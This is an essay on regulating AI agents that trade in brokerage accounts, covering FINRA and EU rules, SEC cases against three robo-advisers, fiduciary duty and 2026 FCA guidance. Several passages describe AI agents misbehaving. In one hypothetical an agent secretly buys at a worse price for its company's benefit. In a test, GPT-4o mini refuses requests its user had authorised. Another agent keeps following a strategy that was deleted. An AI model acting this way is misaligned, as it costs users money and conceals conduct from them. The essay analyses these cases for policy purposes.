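Brokers with discretionary authority have further duties under FINRA's *3260. Discretionary Accounts*, which remains in force. The customer must authorise a named individual in writing, and the firm must accept the account in writing. A designated person at the firm must promptly approve each discretionary order in writing and frequently review every discretionary account for excessive trading.

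This review is close to the oversight that many users of AI agents might hope someone else is providing. The reviewer works for the firm, looks at individual orders and does not depend on the customer to report a problem. But prompt approval can come after the order has gone out, so the review may only limit the damage.

Rule 3260 applies when the broker, its employee or someone acting for it has discretion over a customer's account. A customer's own AI assistant acts for the customer, so the rule would not normally cover it. An agent supplied by the broker fits the rule better, but the requirement to name an individual makes little sense for software.

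Human review would also be very expensive at the speed software can trade. Suppose each of the 150,000 agent accounts at Robinhood placed one order a day, and a reviewer spent ten seconds on each. Reviewing a day's orders would take about 417 hours, or 52 people working eight-hour shifts. If every agent traded once a minute all trading day, the firm would need more than 20,000 reviewers. A firm could have software check every order and send only the unusual ones to a person, but that would be a different safeguard from the one in the rule.

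Under an exception in Rule 3260, a customer can ask a broker to buy or sell a definite amount of a particular security and let the broker choose the price and time, normally until the end of that day, without granting full discretionary authority. The exception covers "Buy $200 of Ford stock today" but not "look for opportunities." Brokers could use a similar distinction between specific and open-ended instructions to decide which agent accounts need stronger controls.

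### A notice when the portfolio falls by 10%

Under the same EU regulation, a portfolio manager must tell a client when the portfolio has fallen by 10%, and again at each further multiple of 10%. The manager must normally do this by the end of the business day on which the portfolio crosses the threshold. A similar requirement applies to leveraged positions in a retail client's account even if no portfolio manager runs the account, so it is one of the few protections here that could protect a self-directed customer who uses an AI agent.

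The manager measures the fall from the portfolio's value at the start of each reporting period, according to an ESMA answer reproduced by Better Regulation. Slow losses therefore go unreported. A portfolio that loses 9% in each of four quarterly periods ends the year down 31% without triggering a notice. A portfolio that rises from €100,000 to €120,000 within a quarter can also lose a quarter of its peak value before the client receives a notice.

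ESMA's *Post-sale reporting* (2017) confirmed that the portfolio notice covered both retail and professional clients. Since a 2021 amendment to MiFID II, firms have had to send it to professional clients only if they ask for it. Retail clients in the EU still receive it.

Britain has abolished the 10% depreciation notice. The FCA's *10% depreciation notifications* describes a temporary policy under which firms had to send a retail client only one notice per reporting period. A Treasury review found support for removing or amending the rule, and the Treasury then laid an order to revoke it, which the FCA expected to take effect in January 2023. A remaining version for certain smaller firms ended in October 2025, after all three responses to a consultation supported its removal.

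There is little evidence on whether the notice helped. King, in *Government looks to abolish 10% drop notification*, quotes a government memorandum reporting that professional clients did not find repeated notices useful. Those clients probably had other ways to follow their investments, and their feedback does not show what retail clients did after receiving a notice. Some may have found a real fault, and others may have sold in a panic. Since EU clients still get the notice, researchers could compare their logins and sales with those of British clients before and after the repeal.

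The nearest evidence comes from the French robo-adviser's emails, which clients responded to much less in falling markets, even though they led to a specific proposed trade. A notice that only reports a loss gives the client less to act on, so it may well prompt fewer corrections. When an AI agent is trading, a broker could go further and pause new orders after a 10% loss until the customer responds. The pause would protect a customer who was asleep, although positions already open could keep losing money.

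### Applying suitability tests to an AI agent

Much of this process would be easy to automate. A broker could collect the customer's profile by questionnaire, as robo-advisers do, and test every order against it. Before accepting an order, the broker's software would calculate its effect on the account, including the share invested in any one company, the amount borrowed and the year's trading costs. It would reject any order that took the account past a limit.

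Suitability tests can limit the effect of a misunderstanding even when they don't detect it. In the ROAR example, a limit of 20% in any one company would stop the agent after 20 purchases, with $2,000 of the $10,000 spent. The customer would still own far more than the $100 they probably wanted, because the broker cannot tell from an investment profile that they meant the order to happen once.

The tests have to apply to orders because an assessment of the agent itself soon goes out of date. A customer might connect an agent in January to buy index funds and tell it in March to trade options. The company behind the model might replace it with a new version, or the agent might keep following a deleted strategy, as one did in DXRG's second system.

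The customer's profile is less reliable than the calculations based on it. The customer's answers may be wrong or outdated, and a broker sees only the accounts it holds, so a customer with agents at three brokers might stay within each broker's borrowing limit and still have too much debt overall.

Assigning legal responsibility is harder than building the software. A broker that runs these tests voluntarily can drop them, set generous limits or let customers switch them off with one tap. Suitability duties are valuable partly because customers cannot waive them. To provide the same protection for AI agents, lawmakers would need to base the duty on something other than a recommendation, such as the broker's decision to let software trade in a customer's account without approval of each order. EU regulators already generally treat automatic copying in copy trading as portfolio management,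 whatever the service is called.

### The case for letting customers take the risk

Many people who open an agent account know they may lose the money and want to try it anyway. They can already buy risky shares themselves without a suitability assessment, and it would be odd to forbid them from giving an agent $500 to do the same. Assessments also cost money. If brokers had to justify every strategy, they might refuse small accounts or allow only dull investments. Customers who wanted more could then move to unsupervised software and a crypto wallet, as Lobstar Wilde's owner did.

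Suitability law gives customers some freedom to act against a broker's advice. Under Regulation Best Interest, a broker does not have to refuse a customer's order that goes against the broker's recommendation.

This argument depends on the customer being informed, which is harder with an agent than with a share because a customer who gives an agent discretion accepts trades that nobody has chosen yet. They learn little from a general warning that investments can fall. They can still understand beforehand the largest amount they could lose, provided that the broker enforces that limit.

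A broker has little reason to question a customer who puts $500 in a separate account where the agent can only buy shares outright, even if the strategy is bad. But if the agent can borrow or trade complex options, the customer's other savings are also at stake. A broker that offers this should have to assess whether the customer can bear the loss, even if the customer has ticked a box beside a warning.

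## Fiduciary duty and the cases against three robo-advisers

In the US, an investment adviser with a continuing client relationship generally has a duty to monitor the client's investments, while a broker who recommends a suitable investment usually does not. US robo-advisers are usually registered as investment advisers, and the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 makes them fiduciaries, who must act with care and loyalty in the client's interest. Between 2018 and 2023, the SEC brought cases under this law against Wealthfront, Schwab and Betterment over faults that had lasted for years.

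### Care and loyalty

The Act does not define fiduciary duty. Courts and regulators have worked out what it requires case by case. The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) describes the resulting duty, which applies to robo-advisers as well as to all other advisers.

The duty of care has three main parts. The adviser must give advice in the client's best interest, seek good terms when it chooses the broker for a trade, and monitor the client's investments during the relationship. Advice in the client's best interest must at least be suitable. An adviser with a continuing relationship must generally also update what it knows about the client, for example after learning that the client has retired or divorced.

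The duty of loyalty forbids an adviser to put its own interests ahead of the client's. The adviser must eliminate its conflicts of interest or disclose them fully enough for the client to give informed consent. Disclosure does not excuse bad advice. An adviser that discloses that it earns a commission on a fund must still have good reason to think the fund is in the client's best interest.

SEC staff had already published guidance for robo-advisers in February 2017. Dechert's *SEC Staff Issues Guidance Update and Investor Bulletin on "Robo-Advisers"* (2017) explains that the guidance suggests ways to meet the duties of disclosure and suitability. It also covers compliance programs, the internal procedures a firm uses to make sure it obeys the law. Robo-advisers need to take particular care with these programs because clients learn what the algorithm does mainly from the website.

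### The duty to monitor

How much monitoring an adviser owes depends on what it has agreed to do. If it charges a regular fee based on the size of the portfolio, the SEC expects relatively extensive monitoring. If it sells a single financial plan for a single fee, it is unlikely to have any duty to monitor afterwards. Some investments also need more attention. An adviser that puts an ordinary client in a leveraged fund designed for short-term trading would have to monitor the fund daily.

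The adviser and client can agree on how often the adviser will review the account, such as every quarter. The adviser must disclose this schedule and whether it will also review the account in between when markets move sharply, and must get the client's informed consent.

An adviser and a client cannot agree to remove the fiduciary duty altogether. A contract stating that the adviser is not a fiduciary would conflict with the Act, even if the client were a sophisticated investor. The SEC also sees few, if any, circumstances in which a contract with an ordinary client can properly claim to release the adviser from liability that the client cannot waive. Robinhood's terms, under which customers assume all risk for their agents' orders, would be hard to reconcile with this standard if Robinhood were acting as the customers' adviser.

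The *Restatement of Agency*, an influential summary of US common law that the SEC cites, gives a reason for the distinction. Someone who signs a broad release cannot foresee all the ways the other party might exploit it, while someone who consents to a particular transaction has a specific risk to assess.

The SEC can enforce advisers' duties even when clients notice nothing wrong, because advisers must keep accurate records of their agreements and SEC staff can examine those records without waiting for a complaint. In a 2021 report on the staff's examinations of robo-advisers, nearly all the firms examined had received a deficiency letter, according to the law firm Seward & Kissel (2021). Such a letter lists problems for the firm to fix and does not necessarily mean that clients lost money. When the SEC brings a case, it can rely on a provision that requires it to prove only negligence,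 not intent to deceive.

### Schwab's cash holdings

Schwab Intelligent Portfolios charged no advisory fee, and Schwab advertised it as having no hidden fees. But the service kept part of clients' money in cash, which it moved to an affiliated bank. The bank lent the cash out, and Schwab kept the difference between the interest on the loans and the interest it paid clients.

From March 2015 to November 2018, Schwab told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount of cash in their portfolios. According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab's own analyses showed that under most market conditions the cash would leave clients with less money for the same amount of risk. The SEC's enforcement director said Schwab actually based the amount on how much money it wanted to make.

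Clients would normally have seen the cash among their holdings, but they could not see what it cost them. The annual cost is

portfolio × share in cash × (return on a similarly safe alternative − interest on the cash)

Suppose a client has a $50,000 portfolio with 10% in cash that pays 0.5%, when a similarly safe alternative pays 2.5%. The cash then costs the client $100 a year, or 0.2% of the portfolio. A $100 advisory fee would be obvious on a statement, but the client would need about 400 years of returns to distinguish this shortfall from chance, even with a benchmark whose returns typically differed from the portfolio's by only 2% a year.

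Three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million to harmed clients, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The total included about $52 million in disgorgement (the surrender of improper gains) and interest, and a $135 million penalty. The SEC did not say in its announcement how many accounts were affected. It credited its examiners with contributing to the investigation.

InvestmentNews reports that some clients had also filed a class action, claiming that the cash had cost them up to $500 million in missed market gains. A federal judge dismissed it in June 2022, concluding that a law restricting securities class actions prevented the court from hearing it. The clients had noticed the problem and sued, but got nothing from that ruling. Their estimate is not directly comparable with the SEC's figures, because missed gains depend on how markets performed.

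The size of the penalty matters because regulators do not catch every fault. If the $52 million is roughly what Schwab gained, the settlement cost it about 3.6 times as much. With p as the chance of getting caught, a firm facing the same figures would break even when

187p = 52

so p is about 28%. A firm that thought its chance of getting caught was lower than this could still expect to profit, leaving aside the damage to its reputation. If it had only to return the gain, it would expect to profit unless it was certain to get caught.

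### Betterment's missed tax losses

Betterment offers tax-loss harvesting, in which software sells funds that have fallen below their purchase price and buys similar ones. The client keeps much the same investments and can use the loss to reduce a tax bill. Part of the benefit may be temporary, because the replacement fund has a lower purchase price and could produce a larger taxable gain later.

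Until January 2016, Betterment generally scanned each account every trading day for losses to harvest. It then split clients into two groups and scanned them on alternate days because of constraints on its total trading volume. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Betterment LLC* (2023), the company did not at the time analyse how this might affect clients, and did not tell those using the service. Whenever the software harvested a loss, Betterment emailed the client that the service "works hard for you automatically, every day".

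The change mattered most when prices fell briefly. Suppose a fund bought for $10,000 drops to $9,500 for a single day. A daily scan could harvest a $500 loss, worth $120 to someone who can deduct it at a 24% tax rate. A scan on alternate days has an even chance of missing it, so the client loses $60 in tax savings on average. If the price stays down for two trading days, a scan on either schedule will find a loss.

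Betterment had two other kinds of fault:

| Fault | When it lasted | Accounts that lost out | Lost potential tax benefits | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning on alternate days | January 2016–April 2019 | About 25,000 | $1.9 million | $76 |
| Undisclosed limits on harvesting for clients who combined Betterment's portfolios with another manager's | September 2017–January 2019 | At least 3,200 | $1 million | About $310 |
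| Two coding errors that disabled harvesting | November 2015–June 2018 and April 2016–January 2019 | At least 700 | $1.1 million | About $1,570 |

The limits in the second row had a sensible purpose, since a client could lose the tax deduction for that year if one portfolio sold a fund at a loss and the other bought the same fund within 30 days. Betterment was at fault for not explaining the limits and for telling clients who chose one outside portfolio that harvesting would "continue to work" for their other goals.

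Betterment's two coding errors did the most damage per account. One affected more than 600 joint trust accounts. The other affected at least 150 accounts because two databases did not exchange information properly. All these clients had switched on tax-loss harvesting, but the software never scanned their accounts. They would have received no harvesting emails, but clients also receive none when their accounts have no losses to harvest.

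Betterment learned of the joint-trust error from a client's inquiry in June 2018 and of the database error from an outside investment adviser's inquiry in January 2019. It fixed both errors but did much less for clients who had not asked about them. It wrongly concluded that the joint-trust error had harmed nobody and told none of the other affected clients. It knew that the database error had lasted nearly three years, but it told clients by email that they might have missed opportunities "in 2018" and paid some of them credits totalling about $28,600.

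Betterment's contract also allowed the company to change the terms without notice and required clients to check the website periodically for changes. In July 2018, Betterment added a clause denying liability for missed harvests and did not notify existing clients. The SEC treated Betterment's failure to give notice of important changes as a breach of fiduciary duty.

Better internal procedures could have prevented some of the harm. From July 2017, Betterment's policy required its compliance chief or a delegate to consider whether software changes made its disclosures out of date. But until April 2021 it lacked an adequate procedure to ensure that compliance staff and engineers communicated, and some references to daily scanning remained into 2019. It also failed to keep proper records of which clients had switched harvesting on between March 2016 and October 2017, so it could not give SEC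 investigators that information.

Betterment neither admitted nor denied the findings, but it agreed to pay $9 million into a fund for affected clients, more than twice the roughly $4 million in lost potential tax benefits. Betterment (2023) said the problems involved less than 1% of all the losses it had harvested since the service began. That is compatible with the SEC's figures, but the average loss of about $1,570 from the coding errors was not trivial for the people affected.

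### Wealthfront's wash sales

Wealthfront sold a similar service. From October 2012 to mid-May 2016, it said in a paper on its website that it monitored all of a client's accounts to avoid wash sales. A wash sale occurs when an investor sells a security at a loss and buys the same or a nearly identical one within 30 days. The investor then cannot use the loss that year, which defeats the purpose of harvesting it, though the tax benefit may return later.

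The SEC's *In the Matter of Wealthfront Advisers, LLC* (2018) found that the statement was false. Wealthfront's software allowed wash sales in some circumstances, such as when it rebalanced a portfolio or a client requested a transaction. At least 31% of the accounts enrolled in the service had wash sales during that period. Wash sales made up about 2.3% of the losses harvested between 2014 and 2016. For a client who harvested $10,000 in losses, that would be $230, or about $55 in postponed tax savings at a 24% rate.

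Wealthfront paid a $250,000 penalty without admitting or denying the findings, and it had to send every client a copy of the order. The penalty also covered other violations, including paying bloggers about $97,000 for client referrals without the required disclosures. Wealthfront managed more than $11 billion, so the penalty was about $23 for each million dollars under management. The case was among the SEC's first enforcement actions against robo-advisers. The order does not explain how the fault was discovered.

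### Faults that showed only against a missing comparison

Clients could see some trace of most of these faults, but they needed a second piece of information to recognise them:

| Fault | What a client could see | What would have revealed it | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwab's cash | Cash among the holdings | An analysis of the same portfolio with less cash | SEC examinations contributed |
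| Betterment's alternate-day scans | Harvesting trades and emails | A record of scans, or of brief losses that the software missed | Not explained in the order |
| Betterment's limits on combined portfolios | Possibly fewer harvests | The algorithm's rules for funds held in both portfolios | Unclear, though an outside adviser asked about harvesting levels |
| Betterment's coding errors | No harvests | Harvests in similar accounts over the same period | Inquiries from a client and an outside adviser |
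| Wealthfront's wash sales | A sale at a loss and a purchase within 30 days | Knowledge of the tax rule and of Wealthfront's promise | Not explained in the order |

Wealthfront's clients had the best chance of noticing the fault. Both trades in a wash sale were in their account records, and US brokers generally report wash sales on annual tax forms when both trades occur in the same account. Even so, a client would have had to connect a line on a tax form with a promise in a technical paper. Betterment's worst faults left no suspicious trade to find because the software had failed to act.

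The joint-trust error is the closest these cases come to a test of whether clients notice a real fault. More than 600 accounts lacked a service their owners had chosen, and about two and a half years passed before an inquiry led Betterment to the cause. Other clients may also have been paying attention, but received a poor answer when they asked or assumed that their funds had not fallen enough to trigger the service. Even attentive clients could easily have missed the error.

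The case also suggests that fiduciary duty may depend partly on vigilant clients, since Betterment learned of both coding errors from people who asked questions. The duty extended the benefit of those questions to everyone else. Betterment compensated few of the affected clients on its own, but the SEC's settlement required it to calculate the harm to all of them.

An AI agent could similarly fail without the customer noticing. A customer might tell it to sell a fund if the price falls by 10%, and a software change might stop it from checking the price. The failure would not appear in the account's order history, because the agent would never have placed an order. Betterment had a duty to keep records of what its clients had chosen, but in a self-directed account, the only record of the instruction may be the customer's conversation with another company's assistant.

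### Who owes the duty when the assistant is general-purpose

Agency law, the common law on acting for other people, treats agency as a relationship between persons. The agent agrees to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and takes on duties to the principal. Software cannot make a legal promise, own property or pay damages, so the law treats it as a tool of the person or company using it.

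Holding whoever uses the software responsible works well for robo-advisers. Betterment was responsible to its clients because it had promised them a service and used its code to provide it. When a customer connects a general AI assistant to a brokerage account, the same principle can make the customer responsible instead, because the customer is now using the tool and in law may simply be managing their own money.

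The assistant's developer could serve as the fiduciary, but developers do not take on that role voluntarily. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026), a report for Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative, reviewed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that none accepted fiduciary duties. The terms consisted mostly of warnings about accuracy and professional advice, and limits on the company's liability. Under Google's terms, for example, users are not to rely on its services for financial advice. Paid versions generally provide more capacity but no additional legal protection.

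These terms may not settle every case. Greenwood notes that a court can later find an agency relationship that a company disclaimed, with a scope that neither side expected. But a customer who has lost money cannot count on such a ruling.

The broker is a weaker candidate if it only carries out orders, since it may not know what the customer told the assistant. Its position is less clear when it also supplies the agent, as Robinhood does in its app.

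A company that builds a trading agent on another firm's model is the strongest candidate for a fiduciary duty, because it writes the agent's instructions, selects its tools and promises a particular service. If it manages portfolios for a fee, it looks much like a robo-adviser, even though another firm trained the model. Greenwood similarly distinguishes model providers from agent providers, and argues that agent providers can accept duties even when model providers refuse them.

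When a customer connects a general assistant directly to a broker, probably nobody is a fiduciary. The developer has disclaimed responsibility for financial advice, the broker has only filled orders, and there is no company in between.

The duty of loyalty matters even if the assistant follows its instructions perfectly. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and $450 and buys it at $450 because the agent's company has a deal with that seller. The user sees a purchase within budget and never learns of the better offer. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. An assistant could choose an index fund for the same reason, and a difference in annual fees would be harder to notice than a $25 difference in price.

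### Proposals for loyal agents

Loyal Agents is a research collaboration between Stanford and Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation. It aims to make AI agents act transparently, securely and in the consumer's best interests, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents*. Staff from Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Visa attended its second workshop, according to Consumer Reports' *Building Trusted AI Agents for Consumers*, though attending did not commit their companies to anything.

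Greenwood offers a way to create loyalty by contract without waiting for courts to decide whether AI companies are fiduciaries. The agent's provider promises specific behaviour that others can check, such as never letting a seller's payment influence a recommendation without disclosing it. A separate file records what the user has authorised, including spending limits, approved sellers and exclusions.

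Companies that sell software to law firms often agree to act as the firm's confidential agent, within stated limits. They do this because, under the 1961 US decision *United States v. Kovel*, confidential communications between lawyer and client can stay protected when they pass through a third party who is helping the lawyer as an agent. Greenwood argues that AI companies could do the same and charge more for it. The comparison is imperfect because law firms have a professional reason to demand these terms, while retail investors may not even read them.

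Greenwood also tested whether a model would keep such promises by instructing OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a small and now outdated model, to act as a fiduciary in 47 scenarios. Another AI model judged that GPT-4o mini behaved as expected in 33 of 40 consumer scenarios and all 7 business ones. In some failures, GPT-4o mini refused a request that the user had authorised. This is a different problem from disloyalty, but it could still cost the user money if they needed to sell.

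The results provide little evidence about conflicts of interest, the central problem for loyalty. Only three of the 47 scenarios tested whether a conflict affected the agent's decision, and the model passed all three. A model that resisted such conflicts 37% of the time would still pass all three about one time in twenty. Greenwood cautions against treating the pass rates as broad evidence. The model had also been told its duties plainly, whereas a real company with a conflict could give its agent very different instructions.

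*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a Stanford policy brief, proposes a legal fiduciary duty for both the developer of the model and the company that offers the agent, especially in high-stakes areas such as finance. Each would have to act in the user's best interest within the delegated task. This would close the gap for general assistants, but courts would have to divide responsibility between the two when, for example, the company gave bad instructions to a sound model.

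Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, takes a narrower approach. It would require agent providers to register with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and would prohibit agents from benefiting their provider to the user's detriment.

### Cost and vague standards

Small accounts generate little revenue to pay for fiduciary service. Vanguard's hybrid service charged up to 0.30% a year, or at most $1.50 on a $500 account. That could help pay for some automated checks but not for a person to investigate anything. If a company had to act as a fiduciary for every user, it might refuse to let its assistant discuss investments at all, and people with little money would lose help that they could not get elsewhere.

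A duty limited to what the user has delegated would reduce this problem. A developer whose assistant only explains what an index fund is would owe just ordinary care in how it presents the service, while a company whose agent chooses and buys the fund would owe much more. The cost per account can also fall quickly when software does the monitoring, since one test could have checked every Betterment account for disabled tax-loss harvesting.

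Another complaint is that "best interest" is too vague to build software around. Some commenters on the SEC's 2019 interpretation asked for a detailed rule instead, but the SEC refused because it wanted a principle that could fit many kinds of service. That principle is hard to apply to an agent whose owner has told it to gamble on memecoins, because advice must fit the client's objectives and a client's stated objective can be a bad idea.

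The three cases were based largely on specific statements the firms had made. Schwab had described how it set the cash allocation, Betterment had advertised daily scans, and Wealthfront had promised to monitor for wash sales. The SEC could compare each statement with what the software did, and did not have to decide which portfolio or scanning schedule was best. If Betterment had never promised daily scans, its switch to alternate days would have been much harder to challenge.

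This supports Greenwood's approach, which relies on specific promises, but it offers less support for imposing a general duty on companies that promise very little. If a developer's terms warn users not to rely on its assistant for financial advice, a regulator has few statements to test.

### Disclosure and delay

Clients cannot waive the fiduciary duty, but an adviser can narrow its practical effect through disclosure. The adviser can agree to review an account only occasionally, or list its conflicts in a document that few clients read. The SEC judges informed consent objectively and allows an adviser to infer it, so a client who never opened the document may still have consented. An AI company could similarly disclose that it "receives payments from some fund providers" and continue to favour those funds.

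Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that disclosure works only if consumers have the time and skill to evaluate it and can go elsewhere if they dislike the terms. Consumers who use an agent may also never see the options it rejected. A more useful disclosure would appear at the time of the trade and state the alternative, such as "a similar fund costs $40 a year less, and we receive no payment for it". Most people could act on that without understanding the company's business arrangements.

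Even a strong fiduciary duty can take years to enforce. The SEC's three settlements came between six and seven and a half years after the faults began, and at least two and a half years after they ended. The delay was tolerable because the clients still had diversified portfolios and had lost only a small part of their value. An AI agent that borrows to trade could empty an account before the SEC knew the account existed. The duty could then help the customer only if the company was still in business and could afford to pay.

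## How regulators treat AI agents with account access in 2026

In 2026, regulators began to explain how long-standing duties such as suitability and loyalty apply to software that can trade or make payments for a customer. Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, published detailed expectations on 24 November. American and EU regulators have mostly addressed financial firms' own use of AI, so their position on assistants that customers bring themselves is less clear.

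### An instruction to "grow this $5,000"

Suppose a user pays for a general-purpose AI assistant, connects it to a self-directed brokerage account and tells it to "grow this $5,000" without asking before it trades. Within a month, the assistant has lost $2,000, including $1,500 on share options that expired worthless and $500 because its connection dropped and it placed the same order twice.

The instruction doesn't specify an investment, a level of risk or when to give up, so the assistant makes the investment decisions. The assistant's developer processes the instruction but doesn't hold the money, and the broker may see only the orders. The law tends to treat a poor choice, such as the options, very differently from a technical error, such as the second order.

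### Which activities need authorisation in Britain

The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) covers regulated firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the regulator is mainly concerned with agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. Activities that may need authorisation include payment services, financial promotions, credit broking and financial advice. A company that carries out a regulated activity needs authorisation even if it calls itself a technology provider.

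A product can also come under regulation after launch. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an application that begins by presenting financial information and later gains regulated functions. Connecting a brokerage account to a general assistant may be enough to raise the question of whether the assistant is regulated.

The FCA acknowledges that the line between information and advice is harder to draw when an assistant knows the user's personal circumstances. Explaining index funds is ordinarily information, but the conversation may amount to advice if the assistant knows the user's salary, debts and age and concludes that one fund would suit them.

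The FCA considers general-purpose chatbots outside its remit, but tools built to give financial advice would probably fall within it, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). The assistant in the example is general-purpose, but it also makes investment decisions, and British law regulates businesses that manage other people's investments at their own discretion. The developer could argue that users are managing their own money with its tool. It is therefore unclear whether the developer needs authorisation, and the FCA cannot settle the question by redrawing the boundary of its remit, because Parliament sets that boundary.

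### What regulated firms must do

A regulated firm remains responsible for an AI system that another company built. Stan (2026) explains in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* that the firm's senior managers answer for the models in their areas. The firm should be able to show that it understands how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates, and what controls those risks require in real time and under stress. If the user had chosen an agent supplied by the broker, the broker would have had to account for both losses.

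The Consumer Duty, in force since 2023, requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers, give them the information they need and support them in pursuing their financial objectives. Firms must also monitor how customers fare and act when results are poor. For AI agents, this includes checking how customers authorise transactions and whether they understand how much authority they have given the agent.

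A broker can monitor outcomes without reading every order. It could compare accounts that have connected agents with similar accounts that don't, and investigate if the first group trades or loses far more. This could reveal a fault that no single customer would recognise, but it might come too late for the first customers affected.

The FCA also asks firms to prepare for agents that customers bring themselves. A firm should work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent is allowed to do, and how the customer can get help. It should also consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs, and what liabilities it would take on by doing so. Each firm answers these questions for itself, so two brokers could treat the same agent differently.

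In the example, the broker would find the duplicate order hardest to defend. Lost connections are common, so the $500 loss was arguably foreseeable harm, and the broker could have held back an identical order that arrived seconds after the first. The options are a harder case because the Consumer Duty does not require a firm to protect customers from risks that it reasonably believes they understood and accepted. A broker that had asked the user whether the assistant could trade options would have a much stronger defence than one that had allowed them by default.

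O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that the regulator wants agents to have clear limits. Separate FCA guidance for consumers suggests either approving each transaction or letting an agent act within predetermined limits. Experiments with coding agents suggest that limits will often be safer, since people approve many bad requests.

### Getting money back in Britain

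The user could complain about the broker to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which handles consumers' complaints about authorised firms free of charge. The ombudsman could order compensation if the broker had treated the user unfairly, but not just because the investments lost money. If the developer doesn't need authorisation, a complaint about its assistant's trading would probably have to go to court.

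Many people misunderstand what protection they have when they use AI for financial guidance. In an FCA-commissioned survey of 5,026 users of retail financial services in April 2026, respondents were asked about investment guidance from a general-purpose AI tool, and only 40% correctly said that there was no formal route to redress. In a July survey of 666 people aged 18 to 40 who had investments or were considering them, 44% of the younger respondents wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated. The FCA has asked AI providers for clear and consistent disclaimers, which may correct these misunderstandings but do not create a right to compensation.

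British law can also let a customer escape an investment contract with an authorised firm if the contract resulted from an unauthorised company's regulated activity, though a court can still enforce the contract if it thinks that would be fair. In *Adams v Options* (2021), the Court of Appeal applied this law to a pension contract that a customer had entered through an unauthorised introducer. If a court found that an assistant's developer had needed authorisation and lacked it, the user could try the same argument against the broker. The argument may fail because the user chose both companies and the developer may not have introduced the user to the broker. Even so, the possibility gives brokers a reason to care about the developer's legal status.

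### The Mills Review

The November expectations followed a review that the FCA's board had commissioned from Sheldon Mills, an executive director. Published on 6 July 2026, the review examined how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. Mills expects AI systems to move from making recommendations to managing money within agreed limits. This could help people who rarely switch providers or cannot get advice, but it could also bring opaque pricing and personalised manipulation.

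Commentators have described the review in almost opposite ways. PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026) presents it as a call for tougher rules, and *The FCA has finally woken up to the AI revolution* (Salem, 2026) describes a move away from a hands-off approach. The law firm Freshfields (2026) notes that the review recommends neither AI-specific regulation nor wholesale reform.

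Some of the disagreement comes from a *Financial Times* interview in which Mills said the FCA would need greater authority and asked the government to examine whether the use of models such as ChatGPT and Claude should come under the regulator's rules. This is compatible with the review's conclusion, because the rules may work well for the firms they cover but cover too few firms.

The review made seven priority recommendations to the FCA. By 19 October, the regulator was incorporating six of them into existing work, according to a speech by Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer. The FCA also plans to work with industry, other regulators and leading AI companies on a framework for agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, but it gave no deadline.

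Rusu also said that reports of major incidents should include significant AI failures and near misses. Such reports could be especially useful for agents. If a broker blocks an agent's duplicate order, the customer loses nothing and has no reason to complain, but a broker without that control could learn from the report. The FCA's examples of good and poor practice, published on the same day, add no new requirements.

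### Four British regulators on personal agents

An agent that trades may also read its user's email, compare products and spend money in shops. The FCA therefore works with the competition, data protection and communications regulators through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF's joint statement of 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), sets out how existing law applies to personal AI agents.

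In April, the forum had warned that agents were outpacing existing oversight and blurring liability, consent and user control, according to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026). Both statements can be right, because the law may clearly apply to the $2,000 loss even if it is unclear which company broke the law.

On 16 November, the four regulators wrote to ministers about their work and their expectations of firms. They complained that "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators" (quoted in Loosemore, 2026, *Latest Agentic Score*). This is a particular problem for the FCA, which supervises brokers continuously but may not hear about a general assistant's new financial functions until people are using them. The FCA plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" to bring together technology companies, financial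 firms and policymakers, but had not set a date when it announced the plan.

### US guidance on firms' own agents

FINRA's 2026 guidance on generative AI warns brokers that agents may exceed their authority or act without a person validating the action, and that tasks with many steps can be hard to trace afterwards. It suggests that firms consider where a person should review an agent's work, how to record its decisions, which systems it can reach and how to restrict what it does.

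The guidance creates no new legal requirements, and it concerns agents that brokers use themselves. A broker that offers an agent in its own app would be wise to follow it, but the guidance doesn't specify who should review the work of an assistant that a customer has connected to their account.

The developer's legal position in the United States depends on whether it is an investment adviser, which the law defines as someone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that publishers of impersonal investment advice did not have to register. Advice from an assistant that picks trades for one person's account is hardly impersonal. Its developer would have a better argument that the subscription pays for a general tool and that giving investment advice is not its business, though this too is unsettled.

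In 2023, the SEC proposed requiring brokers and advisers to eliminate or neutralise certain conflicts of interest in technology that guides investors' behaviour, even when the firm made no recommendation. It withdrew the proposal in June 2025. The rule could have covered a broker's own agent, but probably not one from an independent software company.

The SEC's Market Access Rule requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls designed to reject orders that exceed set credit, price or size limits or appear to be duplicates. These controls might have caught the $500 error. However, they exist mainly to protect markets and brokers, and they may not stop an assistant from making many bad trades that are small, correctly priced and different from one another.

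The options trades also needed the broker's permission. Under FINRA's rules, a firm must collect information about a customer and specifically approve the account before accepting an options order. If the broker had approved the account carelessly, the user could argue that in FINRA arbitration. Otherwise, brokers' terms generally make the customer bear losses from an outside agent's decisions.

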